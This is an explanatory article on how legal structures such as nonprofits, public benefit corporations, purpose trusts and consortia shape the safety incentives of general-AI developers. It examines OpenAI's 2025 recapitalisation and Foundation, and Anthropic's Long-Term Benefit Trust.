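# Nonprofit and Consortium Structures for Developing General AI Safely

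## Why the form of the developer might matter

Nonprofit and consortium structures are legal arrangements that put someone other than ordinary investors in charge of an organisation building general AI. General AI, or AGI, means a system able to do most of the intellectual work that people can do, though companies define it differently. Two leading developers use such arrangements. A nonprofit controls the commercial company of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and a trust with no financial stake can elect most of the board of Anthropic, which makes Claude. Others have proposed laboratories that sell no products, or a single laboratory shared by many states. Supporters of these designs think that a developer's legal form affects how carefully it acts. Critics think that financial and competitive pressures will override any charter.

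### The incentive problem

The case for unusual structures starts from the economic idea of an externality, an effect of an activity that is not reflected in its cost. Laster (2024) explained it in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a decision of the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears company-law disputes in the state where OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are all incorporated. The judge described a factory that can use a cheap process that pollutes more or a costly one that pollutes less. The owners keep all the extra profit from the cheap process but feel little of the pollution, because it spreads over the whole neighbourhood.

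An AI developer is in a similar position when it sells a model that some customers will misuse. It keeps the revenue, while most of the victims had no part in the sale. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies have less reason to pay for safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, as many AI harms are. A developer that holds back a model for more tests may also lose customers to a less careful rival. Training a leading model already costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, so few developers can go long without new revenue or investors.

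A hypothetical example shows how a developer's incentives can differ from society's interests. Suppose three months of extra testing would cost a developer $1 billion in sales, most of which would go to a competitor, but would remove a 1% chance of an accident doing $500 billion of damage. The tests would be worth about $5 billion to society. But a company can't pay more than it has. If the developer would go bankrupt after paying $50 billion, the tests would save it only 1% of that, or $500 million. This is half of what they would cost, so a purely profit-seeking developer would skip them. The calculation also assumes that courts would make the developer pay as much as it could, which is optimistic.

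An anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that drew on 272 experts, argued that AI powerful enough to automate the economy could earn its developers trillions of dollars, but that they would never face liability for the deaths if it led to human extinction. The expert called this "privatized profits but socialized harms", but added that each developer's recklessness also endangers the employees of every other developer, so the people making these decisions have more than money at stake.

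Benefits spill over as well as harms. Laster pointed out that a company's research also helps people who never pay for it, and patients waiting for an AI-designed drug would be worse off if it were delayed. The incentive problem therefore supports the claim that developers will take too few of the precautions that cost them money and mainly protect other people, but it does not prove that they build too fast overall.

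Economists usually propose correcting externalities from outside the firm. Laster listed three remedies: regulation, a tax equal to the harm and subsidies for cleaner competitors. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI, with environmental damage and the costs of cyberattacks among the costs that developers leave others to bear. Proposals about legal form tend to come from people who do not expect such remedies to arrive in time. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who had advised Anthropic's founders as outside counsel, wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the founders believed AI might soon become immensely powerful and that outside laws and norms did not yet restrain the companies building it. The founders therefore tried to change what their own directors would be accountable for.

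### What the directors of an ordinary company owe

The board of directors of a Delaware corporation runs the business or oversees the people who do. Directors owe duties to the corporation and its shareholders. In Laster's summary, they must try to maximise the corporation's long-term value for the shareholders, who own whatever is left after everyone else has been paid.

In the case before Laster, Meta shareholder James McRitchie tried to use that duty to curb externalities. He argued that sensible investors spread their money over the whole market, so if Meta raises its own profit by damaging the wider economy, they gain a little on Meta and lose more on everything else they own. He concluded that directors who serve their shareholders should manage Meta for the good of the economy. Laster dismissed the suit, holding that directors serve shareholders as owners of that one company and that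 the duty does not cover the shareholders' other investments.

Laster wrote that directors still can and should consider effects on society that bear on the company's long-term value, since a pariah firm will not stay valuable. Under the business judgment rule, courts also rarely second-guess an informed board with no conflict of interest. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024), a commentary on the decision, stressed that this deference leaves boards free to consider diversified investors' wishes, though nothing compels them to. An ordinary board could thus postpone a model for six months and, if sued, explain that a disaster would have ruined the company, but it could not safely explain that it had put humanity ahead of its shareholders.

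Directors have less of this freedom when someone offers to buy the company. Under the *Revlon* rule, named after a 1986 case, directors selling control must seek the best price reasonably available. In an interview for *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis said that even if Twitter's directors had thought Elon Musk the wrong person to police public debate, refusing his offer would have breached their duties because it was so far above their advisers' valuation. Under the same rule, an AI developer's directors might have to give the highest bidder control of its models and of when to release them.

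Laster did mention a way out. Delaware lets a company's founders write different duties into its charter.

### Four legal forms

A **nonprofit** may earn a lot of money but may not distribute the surplus to the people who control it. Lawyers call this the non-distribution constraint. The best-known theory of why it is useful comes from the legal scholar Henry Hansmann. When buyers cannot judge what they are getting, a problem he called contract failure, they have reason to trust a seller who cannot personally profit from cutting corners. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (2025) gives the example of parents, who might prefer a nonprofit college for that reason. The post summarises Hwang and Lund's *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, which disputes how much the theory still explains. Rankings now give applicants plenty of information about colleges, while dental practices,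 whose patients can hardly judge the work, mostly run for profit.

Hansmann's reasoning is somewhat persuasive for AI, where developers know much more than outsiders about their training data and internal tests. But the constraint only limits what a nonprofit can do with its surplus, so a nonprofit laboratory can still pay high salaries, pursue revenue and rush development.

Nonprofits can also own businesses. In *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*, Eldar and Ørberg distinguish two reasons for doing so. The foundations behind Novo Nordisk, Ikea and Rolex own a company mainly for its income, which they spend on good causes, and the company behaves much like its competitors. Other nonprofits control a company to govern how it operates. Eldar and Ørberg put OpenAI, as it stood before its 2025 restructuring, in this second group. The difference matters for safety because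 a charity that depends on a company's profits has its own reason to want them large.

A **public benefit corporation**, or PBC, is a for-profit company with shareholders, but its directors have a different duty from those of an ordinary company. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, they must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit named in the charter. Delaware created the form in 2013, and its users include the online education company Coursera, Anthropic, and OpenAI's commercial arm. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its planned public share sale, states the company's public benefit as responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI for humanity's long-term good.

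The statute assigns no weights to the three interests. A director meets the duty to balance them by making an informed and disinterested decision, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Directors owe no duty to the individual members of the public whose interests they balance. At least every two years, the company must report to its shareholders on how well it has served the public benefit, but it need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it.

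The first written ruling on how this duty works in a sale of control came in July 2026. According to the law firm Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC* (2026), MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, was running out of cash. Its board accepted a rescue that let two lenders convert debt into shares at $2.25 each, compared with $15.50 in the last funding round, raising their stake from about 25% to about 85%. Other shareholders sued, arguing that the board should have found a better deal. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook dismissed the case and held that the best-price rule does not bind PBC directors. Another law firm, Wachtell Lipton (2026), summarized the ruling as meaning that these directors "can and must" weigh the other interests.

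So the board of a PBC, unlike that of an ordinary company, could turn down a bid like Musk's for Twitter. But the law does much more to permit such a refusal than to require it. As Cooley's lawyers noted, MPower's directors won because the shareholders never alleged that they had failed to balance everyone's interests, though the record did not affirmatively show that they had. A board that weighed safety carefully and then chose the money would probably be protected too. Since 2020, a PBC has also been able to give up its status without a supermajority vote of its shareholders.

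Reporting has also been a weak check so far. Chakravorti's (2026) stronger complaint in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* is that Anthropic's disclosures about its public benefit describe effort rather than results. He also complained that the filing covers the harm AI could do to shareholders but not to everyone else, which is a little unfair because a prospectus is meant to warn investors.

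A **purpose trust** holds property to serve a goal instead of named people. The named people in an ordinary trust can sue if the trustees misuse the property. A purpose trust has nobody in that position, so Delaware's statute, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, provides for an "enforcer". The trust's founding document can name one, and the Court of Chancery can appoint one if nobody is serving. The goal must be attainable but doesn't have to be charitable. If the trust holds voting shares in a company, its trustees can steer that company without taking its profits. Eldar and Ørberg describe such a split at the clothing company Patagonia, where a purpose trust manages the firm and a separate nonprofit receives the money.

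A **consortium** is a body through which several companies or states pool money, staff or authority for a shared task. Companies form one by contract and states by treaty, as European governments did in the 1950s with CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. A consortium can be a nonprofit, a company or an international organisation. How cautious it is depends largely on what its members want and how they vote.

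### Five questions for any design

Labels like "nonprofit" or "PBC" settle less than they seem to. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) treats an organisation's structure and incentives as central to how it handles risk, but also warns that this kind of governance can decay into "formalistic compliance", where the committees exist and nothing changes. Five questions help to get past the label:

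1. Who chooses the directors, and who can remove them?
2. What duty do the directors owe, and to whom?
3. Who receives the surplus?
4. Who can stop a release?
5. Who can go to court if the directors neglect their duty?

A developer's legal structure can change in one respect and stay the same in others. Turning an ordinary company into a public benefit corporation (PBC), for instance, changes the directors' duty, but the shareholders still elect the directors and collect the profits.

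Meta is a good test case of an ordinary listed company because it builds AI models and McRitchie's lawsuit put much about its internal workings on record. The figures and events below come from his complaint, which Laster had to take as true when deciding whether to dismiss the case.

Meta's shareholders elect its directors, but publicly traded shares carry one vote each, while shares reserved for insiders carry ten. Mark Zuckerberg owned 13.6% of the equity but held a majority of the votes, so in practice he could choose the board. At a listed company without a controlling founder, large institutional investors would have the most say. In both cases, the directors owe their duty to the shareholders as owners, and users count only so far as their treatment affects the company's value.

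The surplus goes to shareholders as well. In 2021 Meta made a profit of $39.3 billion and spent more than $44 billion buying back its own shares, which raises each remaining shareholder's percentage ownership. In its own defence, the board cited $5 billion of safety spending. Meta also required directors from outside the company to hold at least $750,000 of its stock, so the people overseeing management gained when the share price rose.

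At Facebook, the power to stop a release lay with management, the board and, above both, Zuckerberg. When the company changed its algorithm to favour reshared posts, internal memos recorded that engagement had gone up and that the site had become "an angrier place". Zuckerberg refused changes that would have reduced the damage but lowered engagement. Shareholders brought four proposals about such harms to the 2022 annual meeting, and the board opposed all of them. Outsiders also have little influence over whether a developer releases an AI model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, found no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

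Shareholders can sue directors for breaching the duty owed to them as owners. McRitchie tried to widen that duty and lost. A teenager harmed by Instagram can sue Meta over her own injury, but she cannot sue its directors for breaching a duty to users, because they owe users no such duty. Even an injury claim may be difficult with AI, since victims will often struggle to trace the harm to a particular design choice.

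People who find these answers unsatisfactory disagree about which of them to change. Some want a nonprofit in control, so that the directors answer to a charitable mission and at least part of the surplus serves it. Others would leave the profits with investors and have an independent trust choose the directors, because they think a safe developer also needs enough capital to stay at the frontier. A third group prefers a noncommercial laboratory, which has no product to ship and no shareholders to pay but still needs a funder. Advocates of an international project would give control to states, partly in the hope of removing the rivals to whom a developer loses ground when it delays. Some critics think no choice of structure is enough, because people inside an organisation can reinterpret or amend its rules when those rules become burdensome. In their view, only public regulation imposed on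 every developer at once is binding.

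## A nonprofit that controls a commercial laboratory

OpenAI is the leading example of a charity that controls a frontier developer. OpenAI argues that general AI needs more computing power than donors will pay for, so a company has to raise and earn the money while a nonprofit keeps final authority over it. Bret Taylor, who chairs both organisations, added in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC* (2025) that the nonprofit would share directly in the company's success, so its resources for good works would grow along with the business. Most disputes about the design concern whether the charity can restrain the company while also gaining financially from its success.

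### From donations to capped profits

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Within a few years its leaders had concluded that the most striking AI systems used the most computing power. When it announced its first commercial company, OpenAI (2019) estimated that it would have to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, supercomputers and staff. Few donors give that much, and donors get no money back if the research succeeds. The non-distribution constraint also kept the nonprofit from selling shares to investors or offering recruits stock, as start-ups do to compete for engineers.

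OpenAI's solution was a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed multiple, and everything above it belonged to the nonprofit. The multiple was 100 for the first round of investors, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. OpenAI expected that if it succeeded, it would create far more value than it owed to investors and staff, in which case most of the money would go to the nonprofit.

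The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's obligation to the OpenAI Charter came first, even if that meant losing their whole stake. The Charter is a published set of principles, including a promise to assist a careful rival in some circumstances. Only a minority of the board could hold financial stakes at any one time, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including decisions about payouts.

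OpenAI LP had about 100 employees at the time and planned to focus on new technology instead of commercial products. It hoped to create safe AGI first and then work out how to earn a return. By July 2019 that plan had changed. Microsoft had become an investor, and co-founder Greg Brockman was defending the licensing of OpenAI's technology. He told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology and would refuse if a licence conflicted with the mission.

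*Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, an online forum post, explained that the 100-times limit applied only to the first round and that OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor, though people often describe the limit as if it covered everyone. OpenAI had expected the later caps to be lower, and in 2021 chief executive Sam Altman put the cap at "single digits now".

Some outsiders doubted that the limits would hold. In *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, AI researcher Alex Irpan (2020) asked what would stop the 100-fold cap from becoming 1,000-fold, given that OpenAI had already changed its structure once. He also worried that directors with a stake in the company might come to dominate the rest. OpenAI had reserved the right to "update our implementation as the world changes". The Economist reported in 2023 that a rule change would let the cap rise over time, and in 2025 OpenAI abolished the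 caps.

### The structure since October 2025

OpenAI's first plan to replace the capped-profit company, in 2024, would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. It dropped that idea after the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened. On 28 October 2025 it instead completed a recapitalisation, in which the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the company became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation then held 26% of the company, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. They all own ordinary stock with no cap on its value.

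A shareholder with 26% would not normally control a company, and Microsoft had slightly more. The Foundation's control comes from a separate class of shares, Class N common stock, which nobody else holds. The main public account of what these shares do is the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement with OpenAI dated the day before the recapitalisation. Under its terms the Foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to:

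- change its stated mission or its corporate governance guidelines
- sell the business or its material assets
- issue more Class N stock
- create other shares that vote on directors, with some exceptions for a class of stock that it can use in acquisitions
- amend its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the holder of the Class N stock

None of these rights depends on the size of the Foundation's financial stake. If new share sales reduced that stake from 26% to 10%, the Foundation would still choose every director. Under the memorandum, the Foundation's own board decides whether to give up the Class N stock.

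The Foundation's strongest sanction is its power to replace directors, but a legal right to dismiss people is only useful if the organisation can survive their departure. The old nonprofit board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days.

The company and the Foundation have the same mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. On most questions OpenAI Group's directors have the usual PBC duty to balance interests, but on "safety and security issues" they may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. The board could therefore postpone a dangerous model without having to argue that the delay was good for the company in the long run.

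This rule has two weaknesses. It applies only to safety and security issues, which the memorandum does not define. Many decisions that affect how dangerous a developer is, such as how much computing power to give its safety researchers or how soon to promise a product to customers, look like ordinary business decisions. The mission is also very broad. A director who thinks AI will soon cure major diseases could sincerely conclude that an early release benefits humanity, and the rule would protect that director as much as a cautious one.

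Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, attached similar conditions to her decision not to oppose the change. In Delaware the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists three aims of her year-long review: to put the safety mission ahead of the company's financial interests, to keep the nonprofit in control, and to get the nonprofit fair financial terms and fair access to OpenAI's technology. The company must also use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission, and OpenAI must give her office advance notice of significant governance changes.

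California obtained more detailed commitments about oversight. The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, a change of the company's mission or a material reduction in the rights of its Class N stock. State officials can hire experts to review such a transaction at the Foundation's expense. Senior company staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's strategy committee must be available twice a year. The company must also publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, which is more than the PBC statute requires.

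These conditions give the state information and some time to react, but no veto. If the Foundation's board agreed to hand over control, the attorney general would have to go to court to stop it.

### Who can halt a release

The Foundation has its most direct power over models through its board's Safety and Security Committee. Under the memorandum, the committee oversees safety practices in developing and deploying models. It can require the company to reduce a risk, and it can halt a release even when the model is within the limits of OpenAI's own safety rules. A contract between the Foundation and the company gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

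*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the procedure in OpenAI's published safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. Ordinarily, the chief executive (Altman) or a designated substitute then decides whether the model is safe enough to release, though the committee can still intervene.

If every release needed the committee's approval, the committee could block a model by doing nothing, but if it only has the right to intervene, the model is released unless it acts. The ordinary procedure seems closer to this weaker arrangement, even though the contract calls the committee's power an "approval right". Stopping a release would then require a few part-time directors to notice a problem, agree that it was serious and overrule a chief executive whose staff know much more about the model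 than they do.

The memorandum gives the committee some access to information. Its chair, Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He receives everything the company's directors regularly receive, plus any other safety material they get. The company must also give the Foundation reasonable access to its staff, research and models free of charge, and if the two disagree about how much access the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides. The committee could presumably use this right to borrow researchers and repeat the company's tests, though the researchers would still be company employees.

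Release may also be too late to be the best point of control. An AI system could cause harm while its developer is still training it or using it internally, as a commenter argued under Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026). The committee's powers partly address this objection, because it oversees development as well as deployment and can require mitigation measures. But the only drastic measure mentioned in the memorandum is halting a release. The memorandum does not expressly mention stopping a training run or forbidding the company to use a model for its own research.

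There is little public evidence about how the committee uses its authority. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that had criticised the restructuring, reported "some limited evidence" in September 2026 that the nonprofit was attempting to fulfil its oversight role. That is mildly encouraging coming from a critic, but it does not show that the nonprofit has made a decision that cost the company money.

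### Nine people on both boards

The Foundation's power over the company is a weaker safeguard if the same people run both. When the recapitalisation took effect, the Foundation had eight directors, including Altman, and all except Kolter also sat on the company's board. In July 2026 the Foundation added two finance executives, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards, which brought the number of people on both to nine.

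OpenAI says the overlap is meant "to avoid fragmented governance" and to make sure that the mission and commercial success advance together. This concern is reasonable, because directors who met only as a charity would depend on the company for news and might learn of a dangerous project after the company had made the important decisions. Under the current arrangement, people with a legal duty to the charity are present when the company makes its plans.

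Ellen Aprill, a scholar of tax and nonprofit law at UCLA, told Stokel-Walker that the 2025 settlement protects the mission better than the earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants. But many of the Foundation's directors also help run the company, and she said that in that position "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She added that outsiders can hardly judge how well the company is governed because it has to disclose so little.

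The problem she worries about can arise even when everyone acts in good faith. A director who has just approved a sales plan will find it harder to vote for a delay that ruins it. OpenAI's 2019 rules dealt with part of this problem by letting only directors without a financial stake vote on conflicts between investors and the mission. The memorandum has no equivalent rule. It requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, as judged by the company's own board, and it calls for conflict-of-interest policies. Directors who sit on both boards must also take annual training on their duties from the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

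OpenAI has also agreed to keep some of the Foundation's directors off the company's board. Kolter sits only on the Foundation's board, and both states required a second such director within a year. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board. He also joined the Safety and Security Committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, from 2017 to 2021. He later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and advised the US government on testing frontier models. He kept his government post, but in that post he will recuse himself from all model evaluations and from anything to do with OpenAI.

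Christiano is an unusually outspoken choice for director. In his personal statement, he estimated a 4% risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI within a year, and 15% within three years. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that joining did not mean he endorsed OpenAI's safety practices. He has no OpenAI shares. Several commenters doubted that one director could change much, and one pointed out that a company can ignore its governance mechanisms.

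Including Christiano, two of the Foundation's eleven directors have no seat on the company's board, which meets Delaware's requirement of at least two. California's wording differs slightly, requiring "at least one current NFP director" besides the committee's chair to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, appointing a new director did not fulfil the promise, and one of the original directors should have left the company's board by the end of October 2026.

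Two directors can warn the rest of the board, but they can't outvote the other nine. The committee also gets its powers from the full Foundation board, which granted them in a September 2024 resolution. Under the memorandum, the Foundation must tell California's attorney general before it materially changes those powers, but it doesn't need permission. Other committee members may also face the conflict that Aprill described. When OpenAI announced that Kolter was joining the committee, its members included Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, who all took seats on both boards in 2025.

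### A cap compared with a share

The recapitalisation also changed how much money the nonprofit can expect. Under the caps, it would have been paid last but received everything above them. Now it gets a fixed fraction of the company's value. The following hypothetical shows how much the two deals differ.

Suppose investors have put $10 billion into a company, with returns capped at 100 times their investment. They are owed the first $1 trillion the company pays out, and the nonprofit gets the rest. Under the alternative, the nonprofit owns 26% of the company from the start. This simplified example excludes employees' stakes, taxes, future share sales and the Foundation's right to extra shares.

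| Total the company pays out | Nonprofit's part under the 100-times cap | Nonprofit's part with a 26% share |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | nothing | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $20 trillion | $19 trillion | $5.2 trillion |

The two deals are equal when the payout is about 1.35 times the amount owed to investors (1 / 0.74). The nonprofit gets more from the share below that point and more from the cap above it. As the payout grows, the cap eventually gives the nonprofit almost four times as much as the share.

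Which deal is worth more therefore depends on how likely an enormous success is. If the company has a 90% chance of paying out $1 trillion and a 10% chance of paying out $20 trillion, the cap gives the nonprofit nothing in the first case, but the cap's expected value is still $1.9 trillion, compared with about $750 billion for the share. OpenAI's actual caps for later investors were lower than 100 times their investment, so the nonprofit would have started collecting sooner on each dollar they put in. But those investors put in more money, and the caps were due to rise.

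Critics made a similar argument about the actual deal. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought a sale at fair market value would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the shares, because it was giving up its claim on the trillions that AGI might earn. OpenAI replied that the Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to get more shares on fixed terms. The Foundation gets these shares if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, and the number increases the further the price exceeds that level.

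The warrant restores some of what the nonprofit lost. OpenAI valued the 26% stake at about $130 billion in October 2025, which made the whole company worth about $500 billion. A tenfold rise in the share price would take that to $5 trillion even if the company issued no new shares. OpenAI describes the extra equity only as "significant", so it is hard to say how much of the old claim remains. Mowshowitz's argument seems strong to anyone who takes OpenAI's own hopes for AGI seriously. The share is a better deal for a nonprofit that expects OpenAI to become merely a very large company, and it provides money much earlier. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, stressed that the Foundation now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives".

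The change also affects incentives. In the example, investors with a cap gain nothing if the company pays out $20 trillion instead of $1 trillion, so they have no financial reason to take risks for the larger sum. Without a cap, they keep 74% of the difference. The nonprofit's incentives change at lower values. Under the cap, it earns nothing from ordinary commercial success and so loses no money by delaying a product, whereas as a shareholder it loses 26 cents of every dollar the company forgoes.

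### A very rich charity with small grants so far

The Foundation is now the largest charity in the United States by assets. It had about $14 million at the start of 2025 and about $167 billion at the end, according to its tax filing, which the New York Times obtained and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes. The total included $140.2 billion in company equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. Almost all of the charity's wealth is therefore in claims on a single company, which it is also responsible for restraining.

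When Taylor announced the recapitalisation, he wrote that the Foundation would first focus on a $25 billion commitment to two areas, but he set no deadline for it. One area is health and curing diseases. The other is what OpenAI calls AI resilience, meaning technical work to protect services such as hospitals, banks and power grids from the risks of AI.

The first grants were much smaller. The nonprofit gave away about $7.6 million in 2024, according to OpenAI's tax filing for that year. In 2025 it awarded about $41 million to more than 200 organisations. Nearly all of this went to 208 community nonprofits in a single round of $40.5 million. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) reported that their work includes AI literacy and mental health support for veterans. The 2025 grants came to about 0.025% of the Foundation's assets that December, though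 it had held its new shares for only two months.

In 2026 the Foundation aimed to spend $1 billion on life sciences, jobs and the economy, AI resilience and community programmes, according to Inside Philanthropy (2026). By early December it had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). The commitments are a large increase in grantmaking and equal 4% of the $25 billion pledge.

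American law does not force the OpenAI Foundation to spend faster. A private foundation, the usual form for a charity with one rich source of funds, must generally distribute about 5% of its investment assets each year, or more than $8 billion on assets of $167 billion. It also faces limits on how much of a business it may own. Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* explains that these rules do not apply to the Foundation because it still qualifies as a public charity. A strict limit on business holdings could defeat the purpose of the design by forcing the charity to give up the company it controls.

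The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reported that other nonprofits have concerns about the Foundation's independence. One reason is that its ties to the company extend beyond the board. Its new leaders include Wojciech Zaremba, whom Fortune (2026) described as one of the few OpenAI co-founders still working for the company.

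Generous grants could do a lot of good, including for AI safety, but they would not show that the Foundation controls the laboratory. A charity that gave away $25 billion and never questioned a model release would resemble the foundations that own a company mainly for its income. OpenAI originally argued that the nonprofit would govern how the company builds AGI.

### What a stock market listing would change

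OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public. In June 2026 it filed confidentially for a listing with the US securities regulator. It had not yet chosen a date, and a federal court had recently removed one obstacle by dismissing Elon Musk's challenge to the restructuring (O'Brien, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). In September OpenAI ruled out a 2026 listing, which *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (The National, 2026) attributed to a decision to prioritise safety. By 1 December the company expected to list in the first half of 2027. It was also trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a $1.25 trillion valuation, having lowered both targets because investors were less interested than it had hoped (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026).

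A listing would formally leave the Foundation in control. Public investors could buy ordinary shares, but the Foundation would keep the Class N stock and continue to appoint every director. Apart from the exceptions for acquisitions, OpenAI would need the Foundation's consent to sell public shares that vote on directors. Directors would still have to consider only the mission on safety issues. New shares would reduce the Foundation's percentage of the company's value. If they made up 5% of the enlarged company, the Foundation's stake would fall from 26% to 24.7%.

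A stock market listing would not require OpenAI to give California 21 days' notice unless OpenAI also wanted to change the company's mission, its control, the location of its headquarters or the rights of the Class N stock. Anyone checking whether a listing had weakened the nonprofit should therefore compare the final charter with the memorandum, especially the clauses on voting shares.

A stock market listing could have some practical benefits. A listed company must publish audited accounts and disclose its main risks, which would partly address Aprill's complaint about secrecy. The Foundation could also sell shares more easily to pay for its grants. At December 2025 values, it would have to sell about 18% of its stake to fund the whole $25 billion commitment.

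But the Foundation would also see every day how much caution cost it in share value. If the Safety and Security Committee halted a major release and the shares fell by 10%, the Foundation would lose about $14 billion on its year-end holdings, more than 300 times what it gave away in 2025. Nine of its eleven board members would also have to explain the fall to the company's new shareholders.

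## A company whose directors are chosen by an independent trust

Anthropic's founders sold shares to investors but let outside trustees choose most of the directors. The trustees run the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a purpose trust, and have no financial stake in the company, so they would lose nothing if it slowed down. OpenAI's Foundation also chooses directors, but it owns about a quarter of the company it oversees and loses money whenever it slows that company down. It is less clear whether Anthropic's trustees could cause a delay, because they pick directors instead of making decisions themselves, and because the stock market listing of November 2026 gave the seven founders a majority of the general shareholder vote.

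### Why Anthropic wanted more than a public benefit corporation

Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation when it announced the trust in 2023, so its directors could lawfully weigh safety against profit. In the announcement, Anthropic argued that this permission was not enough. Only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and companies often pay directors in shares, so a director who favours the public over investors gains little and risks losing their seat. Anthropic also thought that AI might create larger externalities than any earlier technology, and the public, unlike customers or suppliers, cannot negotiate over them.

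Anthropic's founders still wanted investors' money. According to Morley and colleagues, the outside lawyers who helped design the trust, the founders believed Anthropic could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales. Safety research on frontier models requires frontier models, which are expensive, and a company that has fallen behind can do little to raise its rivals' standards. A public benefit corporation can raise the money by selling shares, even when a trust chooses directors for its board.

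Anthropic wanted the trust for extreme events. Trustees could, for example, make sure that the company's leaders had an incentive to test future models for catastrophic risks, or to protect those models from hackers working for foreign governments, even if a rival got to market first. Anthropic did not expect the trust to intervene in everyday decisions or ordinary commercial strategy, where it thought that what was profitable was usually also good for the public.

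This reasoning is plausible as long as serious conflicts between safety and profit are rare. Most trustees have had demanding jobs elsewhere, and such people might manage one crisis every few years. If every new model raised the same conflict, they would have to leave nearly all the work to the directors they had chosen.

### The 2023 design

Anthropic planned the trust before announcing it. Its first investment documents, from 2021, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would not elect a director until 2023. In the meantime, the company had lawyers look for weaknesses in the plan. After its third large funding round, it amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the trust can hold. Class T carries the power to elect and remove certain directors but almost no claim on the company's profits.

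Under the original plan, the trust would elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or as the company reached fundraising targets. It would have a majority within four years in any case. Anthropic phased in the trust's power because it thought a young company works better with simple governance, and because it wanted time to correct mistakes in an experimental structure. It also gave its newer investors a board seat of their own, so that they would always be represented.

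Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, Kanika Bahl of the anti-poverty charity Evidence Action, Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures US, Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors, as the boards of many hospitals do. They must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about new trustees and consider their views, but Morley and colleagues don't mention the company having a veto.

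Each trustee serves one year at a time. The short term lets the others drop a colleague who is doing a bad job. But three trustees who agreed could also replace the other two within a year, so the system protects a dissenting trustee much less than a long fixed term would.

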